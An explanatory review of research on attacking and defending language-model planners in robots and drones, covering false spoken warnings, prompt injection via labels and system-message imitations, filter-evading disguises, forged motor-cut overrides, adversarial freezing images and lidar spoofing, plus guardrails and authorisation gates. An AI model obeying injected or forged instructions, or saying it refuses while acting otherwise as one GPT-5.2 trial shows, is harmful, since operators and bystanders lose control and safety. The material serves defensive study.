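Steinberg and Gal then compared seven standing instructions, using the five phrases that caused the most hard stops. In the table, "Disruption" includes hard stops, and the average columns are simple means across the four models.

| Instruction to the model | Hard stops, average | Disruption, average | Disruption, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
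| Treat speech as trustworthy | 67.6% | 72.1% | 45.0–96.0% |
| Act only on a registered voice | 57.8% | 69.5% | 44.0–100% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 30.6% | 49.7% | 10.8–86.0% |
| Be cautious and alert the operator, but don't stop | 24.2% | 53.0% | 25.0–100% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% | 14.2–100% |
| Ignore all speech | 11.7% | 40.9% | 5.0–98.0% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings in five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% | 5.4–87.0% |

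The 67.6% figure is for strong phrases. Across all fifteen phrases, models without a protective instruction stopped in 9.6% to 40.4% of trials. When there was no warning, they stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials, so the warnings caused almost all of the hard stops.

Some instructions made hard stops more common. Telling InternVL to check the camera raised its hard-stop rate from 45% to 71%. Telling Qwen to act only on a registered voice raised its rate from 84% to 94%. A model that reads a transcript cannot recognise a voice. An operator who changes models would need to test the instruction again.

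Models told to ignore speech also ignored real warnings. Steinberg and Gal report that all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards under this instruction, and GPT-5-Nano to only 0.6%. They conclude that every instruction that reduced the attack also suppressed the response to real danger. Their published figures don't fully support this, because they include hazard responses only for this instruction, with no comparable figure for the trusting one. False descriptions of hazards rarely caused a hard stop either, so it's hard to judge how much of the response the instruction removed. A model told to ignore speech will presumably miss spoken warnings, but the size of the loss is uncertain for this instruction and unknown for the other five.

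### Counting disruption

A robot can fail to do its job without a hard stop. The disruption success rate counts this:

disruption success rate = trials in which the robot did something that did not advance its task ÷ all trials

The disruption rate includes false alerts to people and replies that merely acknowledge the warning. When told to ignore speech, Qwen made a hard stop in 10% of trials. In another 88%, it replied that it had heard the warning and would carry on with its task. Its disruption rate is therefore 98%, although most of the replies expressed the right intention.

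Steinberg and Gal count these replies because each one uses up a turn that could have advanced the task. If the warnings keep coming, a robot that has to query its model before every action may never get to its next step. A drone whose autopilot is already flying to the next gate would lose less, since it can keep flying while the model replies.

To measure the attack's effect, the researchers subtract the disruption rate without a warning. For Qwen, the paper gives that rate as 5% to 25% in one place and 9.8% to 59.8% in another, depending on the instruction. It also reports that the attack added 31.5 percentage points to reach the 98%, which implies a starting rate of 66.5%. If that is correct, about two thirds of the disruption would have happened without an attacker. The hard-stop figures are more reliable because their starting rate was close to zero.

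### When warnings seem to agree

Repeating a warning did not consistently make models more likely to stop, but following it with a different one often did. The table lists hard stops for the six strongest phrases.

| Warnings in the transcript | Gemini | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 70.0% |
| The same one twice | 75.0% | 69.4% | 35.8% | 45.8% |
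| Two different ones | 77.5% | 96.7% | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The same one three times | 80.0% | 59.4% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
| Three different ones | 98.3% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 90.0% |

Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as corroborating each other. That would be reasonable if the warnings came from separate sources, but one attacker supplied them all. The models' written reasons give this explanation some support. They mentioned more than one type of evidence for 63.0% of stops after two different warnings, compared with 46.1% after a repeated warning.

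Another possible explanation is that a varied set is more likely to include a phrase the model is sensitive to. The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing pairs of stop commands with pairs made up of one command and one hazard. The mixed pairs did better, but only by 31.3% to 28.0%, so the researchers seem right to describe corroboration as a hypothesis.

The paper's summaries overstate the effect. Some describe different warnings as two to four times as effective as repeated ones, and others as two to eight times, but the ratios in the table range from 1.0 to 2.7. The introduction also attributes the headline rate of 98.3% to longer conversations, when it comes from three different warnings at a single decision point.

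Qwen had the highest rate in the four-turn conversations, 87.0%. Steinberg and Gal compare this with 28.2% in single trials and conclude that conversation makes the attack three to four times as effective. But in single trials with the five strongest phrases, Qwen stopped 84.0% of the time and GPT-5-Nano 70.4%, and GPT-5-Nano's rate in conversation was only 24.2%. The increase may therefore depend largely on which phrases were included in each average.

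Requiring corroboration also makes the drone question an instruction to end its patrol, which is the instruction with the fewest fixed limits. A rule that waits for three consistent warnings will usually block a single false one, but an attacker can send three as easily as one. The drone would need confirmation from a source the attacker doesn't control.

### Removing the safety training

Safety training, which teaches models to take danger seriously, does not seem to explain these early stops. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen whose weights had been edited to remove the effects of that training. It stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version.

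So the training doesn't seem to cause the problem, at least in Qwen. The researchers think the models stop because they have learned to follow instructions in general, including commands to stop. The edited model was also much less useful. Even without a warning, it did something disruptive in 65% to 95% of trials, and its response rate to real hazards fell from 1.6% to zero.

### Does this apply to drones?

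Steinberg and Gal didn't test a drone, so any conclusion about patrols is an inference. The inference is plausible because a drone's planner may be the same sort of model and may also choose from a list of actions that includes stopping. But rotor noise would make speech hard to pick up, and many drones have no microphone, so a false warning would more likely reach the planner as a sign, a weather notice, a message from another drone or a false sensor summary. A drone can also check some claims, such as that its battery is low, against its own instruments.

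Tests on drones have covered related attacks but have not established whether an attacker can make a drone end a patrol early. Burbano and colleagues list aborting a mission as a possible attacker goal and give the example of a sign that makes a police drone give up a pursuit, but their drone experiments covered only landing sites and tracking. *α³-SecBench* (2026), a test suite for language-model drone agents, includes false lidar readings that show an obstacle where there is none, as well as attacks that may break no safety rule but still impair the mission. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) notes that little work protects the reports on sensors, radio links and energy that a drone's language model receives. A drone would rely on these reports to decide whether to return early.

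In the most direct test, Ramos Silva and Burke sent a forged override through the operator's channel, ordering the model to cut the motors, climb far too high and erase the flight logs. Their main simulated trials covered eleven model configurations. One, Grok 4.20 with reasoning switched off, cut the motors in all ten of its trials, but the same model refused every time with reasoning switched on. In smaller tests, a model with about four billion parameters and another with 235 billion also cut the motors. They tried the order once on a real aircraft, and the model refused it.

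In one simulated trial, GPT-5.2 rejected every part of the false order in its reply, but then called the emergency stop in the mode that cuts the motors. Ramos Silva and Burke originally scored this as a failure but changed it to a pass, because their server should have asked for confirmation and didn't. An attacker who wanted the drone out of action would still have succeeded. A test that checks only whether the model refuses the order would miss the emergency stop.

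These trials used a forged order from a supposed operator, not a stranger's warning, so their rates can't be used in place of the household rates. An accidental fault in the same project is closer to a false warning. A battery tool could report an invented charge of 10% when the battery had not been calibrated, which contributed to some models' refusals to fly. In the opposite fault, one autopilot reported a charge of 77% as 77 when the server expected 0.77. Without a correction, the server's low-battery thresholds could never have taken effect, and a drone that dismisses warnings too readily may crash.

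### Paralysis through altered images

An attacker can also stop a robot without giving it a reason to stop. A vision-language-action model produces codes that stand for movements, and one code may end the sequence or mean "do nothing". In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) slightly altered camera images so that the model would keep producing that code whatever the user asked.

In tests of three models on simulated robot-arm tasks, the altered images froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and π0 in 59.8%, an average of 76.2%. The alterations changed no colour value by more than 4 levels out of 255. Random noise of the same strength froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never froze the other two, so the carefully chosen pattern caused nearly all of the effect.

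The attack tends to persist because a robot that doesn't move keeps seeing much the same scene. Wang and colleagues warn that people may mistake a frozen robot for one that is on standby or has finished its task. A drone controlled this way would probably hover, since its autopilot would still keep it stable, but they didn't test one.

This attacker needs far more access than someone who shouts a warning. They must have the model's weights and be able to alter the images it receives, which suggests a supplier or an insider. But the attack would be harder to investigate than a false warning, because the only record may be a series of "do nothing" codes from the robot.

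### When to honour an unverified warning

Suppose the drone is an hour into its patrol when it receives a message from an unknown sender saying that a helicopter is about to land inside the fence. The numbers in this example are invented.

There is a 2% chance that the message is true. If it is true and the drone flies on, the average harm is $100,000, given that most such flights would miss the helicopter. Losing the rest of the patrol costs $500.

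- Expected harm from flying on: 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000
- Cost of landing: $500

Landing is cheaper, and would remain so until the chance of a real helicopter fell below 0.5% ($500 ÷ $100,000). A cautious operator would therefore land even if 99 out of 100 such warnings were false, which an intruder can exploit by sending a false one.

The calculation assumes that every lost hour costs the same, but an intruder who sends a false warning plans to use the gap in the patrol. Suppose that 20% of such messages come from intruders, who cause an average loss of $20,000 if the drone lands, and that 78% are honest mistakes. Landing now costs 0.80 × $500 + 0.20 × $20,000 = $4,400, and flying on becomes the better choice. The better choice therefore depends on how often people lie to the drone, which an operator will rarely know.

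A third option is for the drone to hold briefly in a safe place and call the guard to check the warning. Suppose the hold costs $50 in battery and lost coverage, and the call gives the right answer 95% of the time. The drone lands if the guard confirms the warning and otherwise resumes its patrol.

| Choice | True warning (2%) | Honest mistake (78%) | Intruder's lie (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
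| Fly on | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Land | $500 | $500 | $20,000 | $4,400 |
| Hold and verify | $5,525 | $75 | $1,050 | $379 |

For a true warning, holding costs $50 + 0.95 × $500 + 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,525. The same method gives the other two entries, using a 5% chance that the guard wrongly confirms a false warning.

Holding leads to much smaller losses than the other options here because a short check avoids most of both large losses. It works only if the drone can wait safely. If about 86% of the harm from a real hazard would occur during the hold, holding is no better than flying on. A hazard that may strike within seconds needs an immediate response, preferably from a sensor and fixed software that don't depend on the language model.

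The check also has to use a source the intruder can't reach. If the drone checks the report of a helicopter by looking for a second message on the same channel, the intruder can send one, and the expected cost of holding rises to $4,179. The guard's telephone or a receiver that detects nearby aircraft would be better sources.

Conventional software should time the hold. When Ramos Silva and Burke asked models to keep a simulated drone steady for about ten seconds, the holds lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 24% came within two seconds of the target. The models had no clock, so they could only let time pass by making further requests.

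An intruder who can't make the drone land may still be able to make it hold its position by triggering false warnings. If the drone holds for one minute to check each warning, a false warning every two minutes would take up half the patrol. The operator therefore needs to limit how many unverified warnings can interrupt a mission. Once that limit is reached, the drone should stop checking each warning and call the guard to deal with the source.

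## Training, filtering and monitoring against injected instructions

A drone loses patrol time if it stops for a guard to check every warning, so operators would like software that recognises false instructions by itself. Developers have tried training the planner to recognise them, filtering the text it reads, checking its plans and monitoring the machine as it works. Any of these methods can miss an attack or block legitimate tasks, and most take time.

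Because attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If, for example, ten of a fleet's 10,000 deliveries were under attack, a check that caught all ten but also blocked 5% of the legitimate deliveries would raise about 510 alarms, about 500 of them false. Staff who had investigated a few dozen false alarms might well dismiss a real one.

### Training the planner to rank its sources

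Developers can train a model to give an operator's instructions priority over text it observes. They collect examples in which a user asks for one thing while a web page, document or picture contains an order to do another, and they reward the model for completing the user's request and ignoring the other order. The examples also have to include observed text that the model should use, such as a warning about a wet floor, or the model may learn to disregard everything it reads.

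A planner that had learned this well could read a notice about Room 103 and still go to Room 101. The training adds no delay during operation, because the same model answers in a single step. It requires the surrounding software to mark the source of each piece of text in a way that outsiders can't forge. It may also make the robot ignore useful text. GPT-5, which resisted the misleading text in Chang and colleagues' pictures, also ignored most of the helpful text.

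Chang and colleagues compared different models, so that result doesn't show what the training achieved. Measuring its benefit would require testing the same model on a robot before and after the training, which none of the robot experiments described so far did.

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Dorzhiev tested five models as the planner of a simulated wheeled robot whose task was to drive to zone A. Text that appeared to come from an object's label directed the robot to zone B instead. Dorzhiev wrote this text in three styles and ran each style 100 times per model. The table shows how often the robot drove to zone B.

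| Planner | Open order to disregard earlier instructions | Text laid out like a system message | Text inside a model's formatting marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Qwen 2.5 and Llama-3-8B never obeyed the open order but always obeyed when the text had a different layout. Dorzhiev suspects that training had taught them to resist words typical of attacks, but did not test this. If that is right, the models learned to recognise a style of attack rather than text that has no authority to instruct them, and a politely worded notice might get past them.

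Size didn't protect the models either. The largest Llama obeyed everything, while its much smaller relative resisted one style.

Each percentage comes from one sentence repeated 100 times with the model's randomness at its minimum, so the table provides little evidence about other wordings. The repetition did improve the estimate for DeepSeek, which looked completely vulnerable to the third style after five runs but had a 61% attack success rate after 100. That 61% still understates its vulnerability, because 15 of the 100 replies missed an eight-second limit and counted as failed attacks. The attack succeeded in 72% of the 85 replies that arrived in time.

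Most of these models are small or old, and the robot was only simulated. The Decoder reported successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that stronger models still fail sometimes.

### Filtering text before the planner reads it

A filter checks each message before it reaches the planner and blocks those that look like attacks. Dorzhiev built one with two stages. The first applies fixed rules, which block any message that names both zones. Any other message that contains suspicious words, imitation system text or an odd layout goes to a second language model, which classifies it as safe or malicious. If that model returns an error, the filter blocks the message. Messages that trigger no rule go straight to the planner.

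The filter cut the average success rate of the three styles of attack across the five models from 83.5% to zero. It also let through all 20 ordinary commands in a small test for false alarms. Dorzhiev then wrote 19 disguised attacks with the filter's rules in mind and tried each one 30 times. The robot obeyed in 58 of the 570 trials (10.2%).

| Disguise | Versions | Filter blocked it | Passed, but planner didn't obey | Passed, and robot obeyed |
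|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Invented business reason | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unusual spelling or encoding | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Claim of authority | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| False statement about the job | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 19 | 14 | 3 | 2 |

Two disguises accounted for all 58 successes. One used a synonym that was missing from the word list and worked every time. The other broke up the letters of the command and worked in 28 of 30 trials.

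The 10.2% figure understates how often the filter failed, because it leaves out three disguises that passed the filter but failed at the planner. Counting them, the filter missed five of the 19, or 26%. A planner better at reading garbled text might have obeyed those three as well.

Both successful disguises passed the first stage as clean text, so the second model never examined them, and in practice the filter was only as good as its fixed rules. Dorzhiev had first measured a success rate of 52.6%, using simpler rules than those in the finished filter.

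Most of the protection came from the ban on naming both zones, which stopped all 11 disguises in three of the five categories. The ban suits a test with two destinations, but it could cause false alarms in a hospital, where an operator might type "Room 103, not Room 101" and the directory beside the lift lists both rooms. All 20 ordinary commands in the test named a single zone, so the test could not have revealed this problem. Even for single-zone commands, 20 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 16%.

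The same filter can examine text from a camera. Dorzhiev made five images of text, one harmless and four containing attacks. Text-recognition software read all five accurately, including a blurred one, and the filter passed the harmless text and blocked the four attacks.

Spoken attacks are harder to filter. In trials that tested only the planner, a speech synthesiser produced recordings of the three attacks, Whisper transcribed them, and DeepSeek received the transcripts. DeepSeek followed two of the attacks in all 30 runs and the third in 29. Whisper's transcript of the third had a word error rate of 91.7%, and the attack's formatting marks had become ordinary words. A filter that searches for those marks would have found little, but the planner still identified the destination. The recordings were not played aloud, so the trials don't show how well the attacks would work on a noisy street.

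The fixed rules should take almost no time to run, and the system calls the second model only for suspicious messages, but the main results don't include measurements of the delay. Adaptive tests, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, have generally shown that a filter can stop every attack its designers listed and still miss a reworded one.

### Why false obstacles are harder to filter

Dorzhiev also redirected the robot without giving it an instruction. The robot's software grouped 360 lidar readings into eight directions, labeled each direction "clear" or "close", and added the labels to the planner's standing instructions. Dorzhiev supplied false readings. When they showed an obstacle ahead, the robot turned, and when they showed obstacles on every side, it stopped. It also stopped when they showed seven directions blocked and the way ahead clear. The attack worked in all 90 trials.

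The filter did not check this channel, and it probably would have found nothing if it had, because a false obstacle report, like a false notice, can look exactly like a true one. Detecting a false report requires comparing it with another source, such as a camera image of an empty corridor, the building's map, or the scan taken a tenth of a second earlier. The test system made no such comparison, so the attack never failed.

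Mistakes are also more serious here. The robot may take a longer route if a filter wrongly discards a notice, or hit someone if the filter wrongly discards an obstacle report.

This attacker needs access to the messages between programs inside the robot, and Dorzhiev points out that anyone with that access could send commands directly to the wheels. False readings are harder to investigate afterwards than direct commands because, in the logs, the robot appears to be responding properly to obstacles. The test used ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, without its optional authentication. Turning on authentication would block this route, but it wouldn't stop someone who spoofed the lidar itself.

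### Checking the plan for harm

A plan check runs after the planner produces a plan and before the robot moves, so it can catch a dangerous step whether the cause was a sign, a spoken command or a fault that a supplier planted in the model.

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), has two parts. The first is a separate language model that turns general rules, such as not harming anyone, into exact ones for the robot's surroundings. It reads the rules, the robot's functions and a current map of places and objects. It never reads the user's request, so a malicious user can't address it. It writes its conclusions in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must always or never happen. If the map shows a hazard in region 2, for example, the formula might be:

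G ¬goto(region 2)

Here G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to region 2. The second part is fixed software that checks the plan against these formulas one step at a time. If the plan satisfies them, the robot follows it; otherwise, the robot receives a safe substitute.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's second part never passes a plan that breaks the formulas. The proof doesn't cover whether the formulas are right, and RoboGuard's failures came from wrong formulas. In some tests, for instance, the first part had to recognise that a hammer could be used as a weapon.

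The attackers in these tests were users who wanted the robot to do one of seven harmful things, such as blocking an emergency exit or secretly watching someone. An automated program reworded their requests until the planner complied. RoboGuard cut the rate of unsafe plans from 92.3% to 2.3%. The rate was 2.5% when the program could test its wording against RoboGuard, and 5.2% when it also had access to the map and the formulas. RoboGuard stopped every attack in a smaller test of 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot. It let through all ten safe tasks in both settings, but ten is a small sample.

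RoboGuard adds one model call to each check. Reducing the computation in that call would weaken RoboGuard. In one set of environments, removing the step-by-step reasoning from its first part raised the rate of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%.

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, begin with the request, before any plan exists. In their system, SafeGate, a language model lists the hazards of the task itself, of the surroundings and of the person the robot is serving. It considers physical injury, distress, the robot's own limits and dangerous after-effects, and it notes any important facts that are missing. The software then matches each hazard to a template, written by people, that says how to prevent it. Fixed rules make the decision:

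- If a severe hazard can't be prevented, SafeGate rejects the request.
- If an important fact is missing or a hazard has no template, it asks a person.
- Otherwise it authorises the request and attaches a contract. The contract lists conditions that must hold throughout the task, conditions for particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot at once.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two general-purpose models and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, on a benchmark of 230 requests.

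| System | Unsafe requests authorised | Safe requests authorised | Ambiguous requests referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 51.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0% | 12.0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 26% | 85.5% | Can't refer |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% | Can't refer |

SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe requests but blocked six of the 83 safe ones. At that rate, a fleet with 10,000 honest deliveries would have more than 700 of them blocked. A clearer weakness is that SafeGate asked for more information on little more than a quarter of the requests that called for it (last column).

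RoboGuard's 39% isn't directly comparable with the 2.3% in its own tests, because the two tests measured different things. Obi and colleagues wrote the benchmark that produced the 39%, and some of its hazards come from missing information, such as a request to bring someone an unidentified bottle. RoboGuard's own tests used three broad rules, on privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas. The benchmark also compared RoboGuard's rules with the wording of each request, whereas RoboGuard normally checks a plan against a live map. An operator can't assume that either figure would hold for a different list of dangers.

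In another simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard allowed 28 of them. The set included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate. The trials on a physical robot produced only qualitative results. SafeGate's first model reads the user's request directly, so a malicious user might mislead it. The benchmark did not include attackers who revised a request after a refusal.

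Some harmful plans contain no step that looks harmful on its own. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, later moves the cup to a table, and then serves coffee in it. The paper's checker first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. A language model judge then examines one action at a time, with a record of what has already happened. If the judge accepts the action, another model call predicts how the room would change, and the judge moves on to the next action.

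The researchers inserted harmful behaviour into ordinary household plans and measured two things:

- recall = harmful plans flagged ÷ all harmful plans
- precision = harmful plans flagged ÷ all plans flagged

Low recall means missed attacks, and low precision means many alarms are false. The table compares judging a whole plan at once with PROTEA's step-by-step method.

| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
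|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902 | 0.807 | 0.940 | 0.924 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.754 | 0.855 | 0.856 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929 | 0.689 | 0.955 | 0.946 |

For these three judges, PROTEA produced more false alarms and caught no more attacks. With Grok, the share of alarms that were false rose from 7% to 31%. Judges that assessed each action in isolation flagged a robot for turning on a second light or throwing out clean towels. PROTEA did help three weaker judges, which had missed 21% to 49% of harmful plans when they assessed each plan as a whole. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the model.

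PROTEA can also be slow, since it needs up to two model calls for every step. A 20-step plan could take 40 calls, or 40 seconds at an assumed one second each. The package robot could check its four-step plan at the desk before setting off, but a drone that replans in the air would use battery power while it waited.

### What a check for harm can't see

Plans that lost something valuable, such as throwing away keys or a phone, were the hardest for the judges in the PROTEA tests to detect, even with PROTEA, which did better on them than the simpler methods. This is a bad sign for deliveries, where the most likely harm is also a loss. A package taken to the wrong room, such as Room 103, may be even harder to detect than a phone thrown in a bin, because taking packages to rooms is the robot's ordinary job.

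RoboGuard's three rules would allow that trip, because it harms nobody, invades nobody's privacy and enters no hazardous area. SafeGate might reject it if given the information that the package held medicine and the person in Room 103 was allergic to it, but it would have no reason to reject a parcel of books. A longer list of hazards wouldn't catch a safe but unauthorised trip like this one, since the same trip would be correct for another order. Catching the error requires comparing the trip with the operator's order, which is the purpose of an authorisation gate.

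Checks for harm are even less useful against an attacker who wants to end a patrol, because they usually respond to danger by stopping the robot. SafeGate's monitor halts the robot at the first violation and then rejects every later action. This is sensible when a person is in the way, but an attacker who could feed the monitor a false reading could use it to end the mission. On a drone, the halt would have to be a hover or a landing. RoboGuard has a related weakness because it depends on an accurate map. Ravichandran and colleagues warn that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures.

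### When a harmless answer moves the robot

All these checks work only if the robot does what the approved text says. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, found that robots already on sale can fail to do so. They tested a robot dog, the Unitree Go2, and three humanoids, the Unitree G1, AgiBot X2 and Booster K1.

In these robots, a large language model interprets what the user says, and a smaller component turns the model's answer into one of the robot's built-in movements. The researchers call this component a model, but they found by examining Unitree's software that it can rely on simple pattern matching. It may search the answer for text that looks like a command, regardless of why the text is there.

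In one case, a user asked the G1 for code containing the name of a punching movement and explained that the code would only print some words. The large model wrote the code. The second component found the movement's name in the answer, and the robot threw a punch. The user had asked for nothing dangerous and the large model had answered correctly, so there was little for a filter on the request or a judge reading the answer to flag.

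Huang and colleagues describe the problem by comparing three versions of an instruction: what the user meant, how the large model interpreted it, and what the second component carried out. On the G1, the first two matched but the third differed. In other cases the large model made the mistake. A user might mention a street without asking to go there, and the model would add a request to walk, which the second component then carried out.

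Built-in safeguards didn't always stop these movements. The Go2 normally asks for confirmation before it leaps forward, but some inputs made it leap without asking, because the large model detected no dangerous request and so never started the confirmation. The K1 normally accepts one action per interaction, but some inputs triggered several in sequence.

An automated program searched for such inputs in about 133,400 trials. On the G1, it found inputs that could trigger 94.1% of the robot's listed actions. An action counted if at least one input reproduced it in any of six repeat trials, so the figure measures how many actions were reachable, not what share of inputs worked or how easily the actions could be triggered.

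None of these robots was making a delivery or flying a patrol, but the same fault could divert a package. If a planner correctly replies, "I will not go to Room 103," a component that searches for the words "go to Room 103" could still start the trip. As with GPT-5.2's emergency stop, anyone who checked only the written reply would miss the fault.

A designer can reduce the risk by keeping speech and commands in separate fields and letting the second component read only the command field. The final check should examine the command that will reach the controller, after all translation. This won't help if the large model misunderstands the user, because the command field will then contain the wrong order.

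### Detecting an attack and responding to it

A monitor that notices something wrong still has to decide what the machine should do next. *α³-SecBench* tests both abilities in language models that act as drone agents. *α³-SecBench* takes written drone missions, in which a model converses with an operator and calls tools, and adds false observations. The attacks cover 175 types of threat and reach everything from the sensors to the network and the language model. The test scores three things:

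- security, meaning whether the model detects the attack and identifies the weakness behind it
- resilience, meaning whether it moves to a safe state in time
- trust, meaning whether it uses its tools reliably and within the rules

In tests that involved no actual flights, 23 models received overall scores from 12.9% to 57.1%. These are composite scores, so a score of 57.1% doesn't necessarily mean that a model stopped 57.1% of attacks. Many models raised an alert promptly, but they were much worse at identifying the weakness and responded inconsistently. Some also invented tools that didn't exist, one of them 686 times.

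The guard could not rely on a high resilience score alone. The test gives a drone credit for falling back to a cautious state when it suspects an attack, which makes sense if the danger is a crash. But an intruder who wants the drone to return home might benefit from the same response.

*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* used a simulation to measure how much data can be lost when the response to an attack is poor. Three drones collected data from 20 ground sensors. A language model read a report on each sensor's waiting data, battery and radio link, then chose which sensors the drones should visit next. The attacker falsified the reports so that the drones would favour some sensors and neglect urgent ones.

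The defence had five layers:

1. Check where a report came from, whether it is recent and whether its values are physically possible.
2. Compare the reported radio signal and battery level with predictions from the drones' positions and earlier visits.
3. Check that the amount of waiting data adds up.
4. Repair any schedule that neglects a sensor.
5. Keep a tamper-evident log, and switch to a fixed scheduler if rejections continue.

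The third layer relies on simple bookkeeping:

data waiting now = data waiting before − data collected + new data

Suppose a sensor held ten packets, a drone collected four, and at most three new ones could have arrived. A next report above nine must be false. The count of collected packets comes from the drone's own receipts over a separate link. If the attacker could falsify that count too, the numbers would still agree and the check would not detect the false report.

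The model carried out the attacker's exact schedule in 6.6% of time slots without a defence and in 0.1% with the detectors. Both figures understate the attacker's influence, because a slot counted only if all three drones went where the attacker wanted.

But the system lost more data with the detectors than without them. The total cost was 79% higher with one detector and 74% higher with the other than in the undefended system. This happened because the system replaced each rejected report with the last one it had accepted. As the attack continued, the model planned from older and older information, so the drones still visited the wrong sensors even though the attacker no longer controlled the schedule.

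The fourth layer detected no attacks, but it reduced the extra packet loss from the attack by 37.5%. It worked because it checked the schedule rather than the reports, so it could send a drone to a neglected sensor without establishing why the planner had neglected it.

Detection also has a limit that better software can't remove, because real measurements contain noise. The second layer has to tolerate small errors, so it can miss an attack that stays within that tolerance. The researchers calculated that an attacker could inflate the reported signal loss by about 2.6% before the layer reacted, and a noisier receiver would allow more. Their simulations agreed with the calculated limits. The defence can only reduce the damage from an attacker who stays inside every limit.

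The same approach could work for the guard's patrol. If the drone receives a report that Gate 3 is closed for repairs, a detector has to decide whether the report is true, but a rule that every gate must be filmed at least once every 15 minutes applies either way. After 15 minutes without footage of Gate 3, the drone flies there and films it, or the guard gets a call saying that the drone can't.

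## Keeping control of the mission outside the language model

The rule about filming Gate 3 works because ordinary software enforces it and the language model can't change it. A designer can protect the rest of the mission the same way. The model may propose any action, but only an authenticated person or service (one whose identity the system has verified) may change the destination, object, area or finishing time. An authorisation gate, fixed software between the model and the controller, compares each proposed action with the approved mission and rejects any the mission doesn't permit.

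The gate can block a diversion without recognising it as an attack. The robot can't deliver to Room 103 until someone with mission authority approves the change, whether or not a notice about the room is true. A gate also adds the independent check that Nagaraja and colleagues found missing between the operator's screen and their robot's wheels.

### Writing the mission down

AuthGuard-R, the gate that Chepuri and Srivastava designed, needs the mission in a form that software can compare with an action. The operator types a request, and a program called the mission compiler turns it into a record with fixed fields. The compiler may use a language model to suggest entries, but fixed rules then check them and the operator must confirm the result. If an important entry is missing or unclear, the compiler prompts the operator to supply or clarify it. For example, the operator must specify which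 package and which office before "Bring the package to the office" becomes a mission.

The table shows a possible record for each mission, with invented details.

| Field | Package for Room 101 | Two-hour patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | D-482, version 1 | P-071, version 1 |
| Machine | Robot 7 | Drone 2 |
| Issued by | Front-desk operator | Night guard |
| Request in words | Take the package from the desk to Room 101 | Patrol for two hours, film each gate, report anyone inside the fence |
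| Permitted actions | Drive, pick up, put down, wait, ask for help | Take off, fly, film, hover, report, return, land |
| Objects | Package 3318 | Gates 1 to 4, people inside the fence |
| Places | Desk, main or east corridor, Room 101 | Inside the fence, landing pad |
| Limits | Walking speed, no video recording | 40 metres high, five minutes of hovering in total |
| Conditions | Put the package down only in Room 101 | Return only at 22:00 or if the battery is below 30% |
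| Expires | 14:30 | 22:10 |
| One-time number | 90417 | 55260 |
| Approval | One operator | One guard |

Confirming the record creates a digital signature, a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly that message. AuthGuard-R computes it like this:

signature = Sign(secret key, H(tag + record))

H is a hash function, which reduces the record to a short digest. If someone changes "101" to "103" in the record, the digest changes and the signature no longer matches. The tag labels the digest as a robot mission, so nobody can reuse a signature from another kind of document. The signature covers the whole record, but only the structured fields control the robot, and the operator's original sentence is included to explain them.

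Software also labels each value with its source. An authenticated operator can create or change ordinary fields, and a supervisor can approve exceptional ones. A trusted sensor can update the robot's position or battery level. Text from cameras, speech, retrieved documents, memory and the model itself can inform a plan, but it can't change the mission. Each value needs its own label because a single prompt may contain both the operator's order and a stranger's notice.

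### Checking each action

Planners express actions in different ways, so another program first converts each action into a standard form that lists its object, destination, settings, tool and provenance. If an entry is missing or ambiguous, the program must reject the action or ask for clarification. It must not replace an unknown package with the nearest one it recognises.

The gate then asks these questions in order:

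1. Is the operator's certificate valid, and does the signature match the record?
2. Is the record complete and still in date?
3. Is the mission active, or has someone completed, cancelled or replaced it?
4. Does the record name this robot?
5. Does the mission permit this action, with this object, place, tool, settings and provenance, in the robot's current state?
6. Does the action have enough approvals?

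If only an approval is missing, the gate requests it. If anything else fails, the gate rejects the action. When all of its checks pass, the gate updates the mission's progress and logs the decision. A separate safety check also examines the action, and the robot moves only if both the gate and the safety check accept it.

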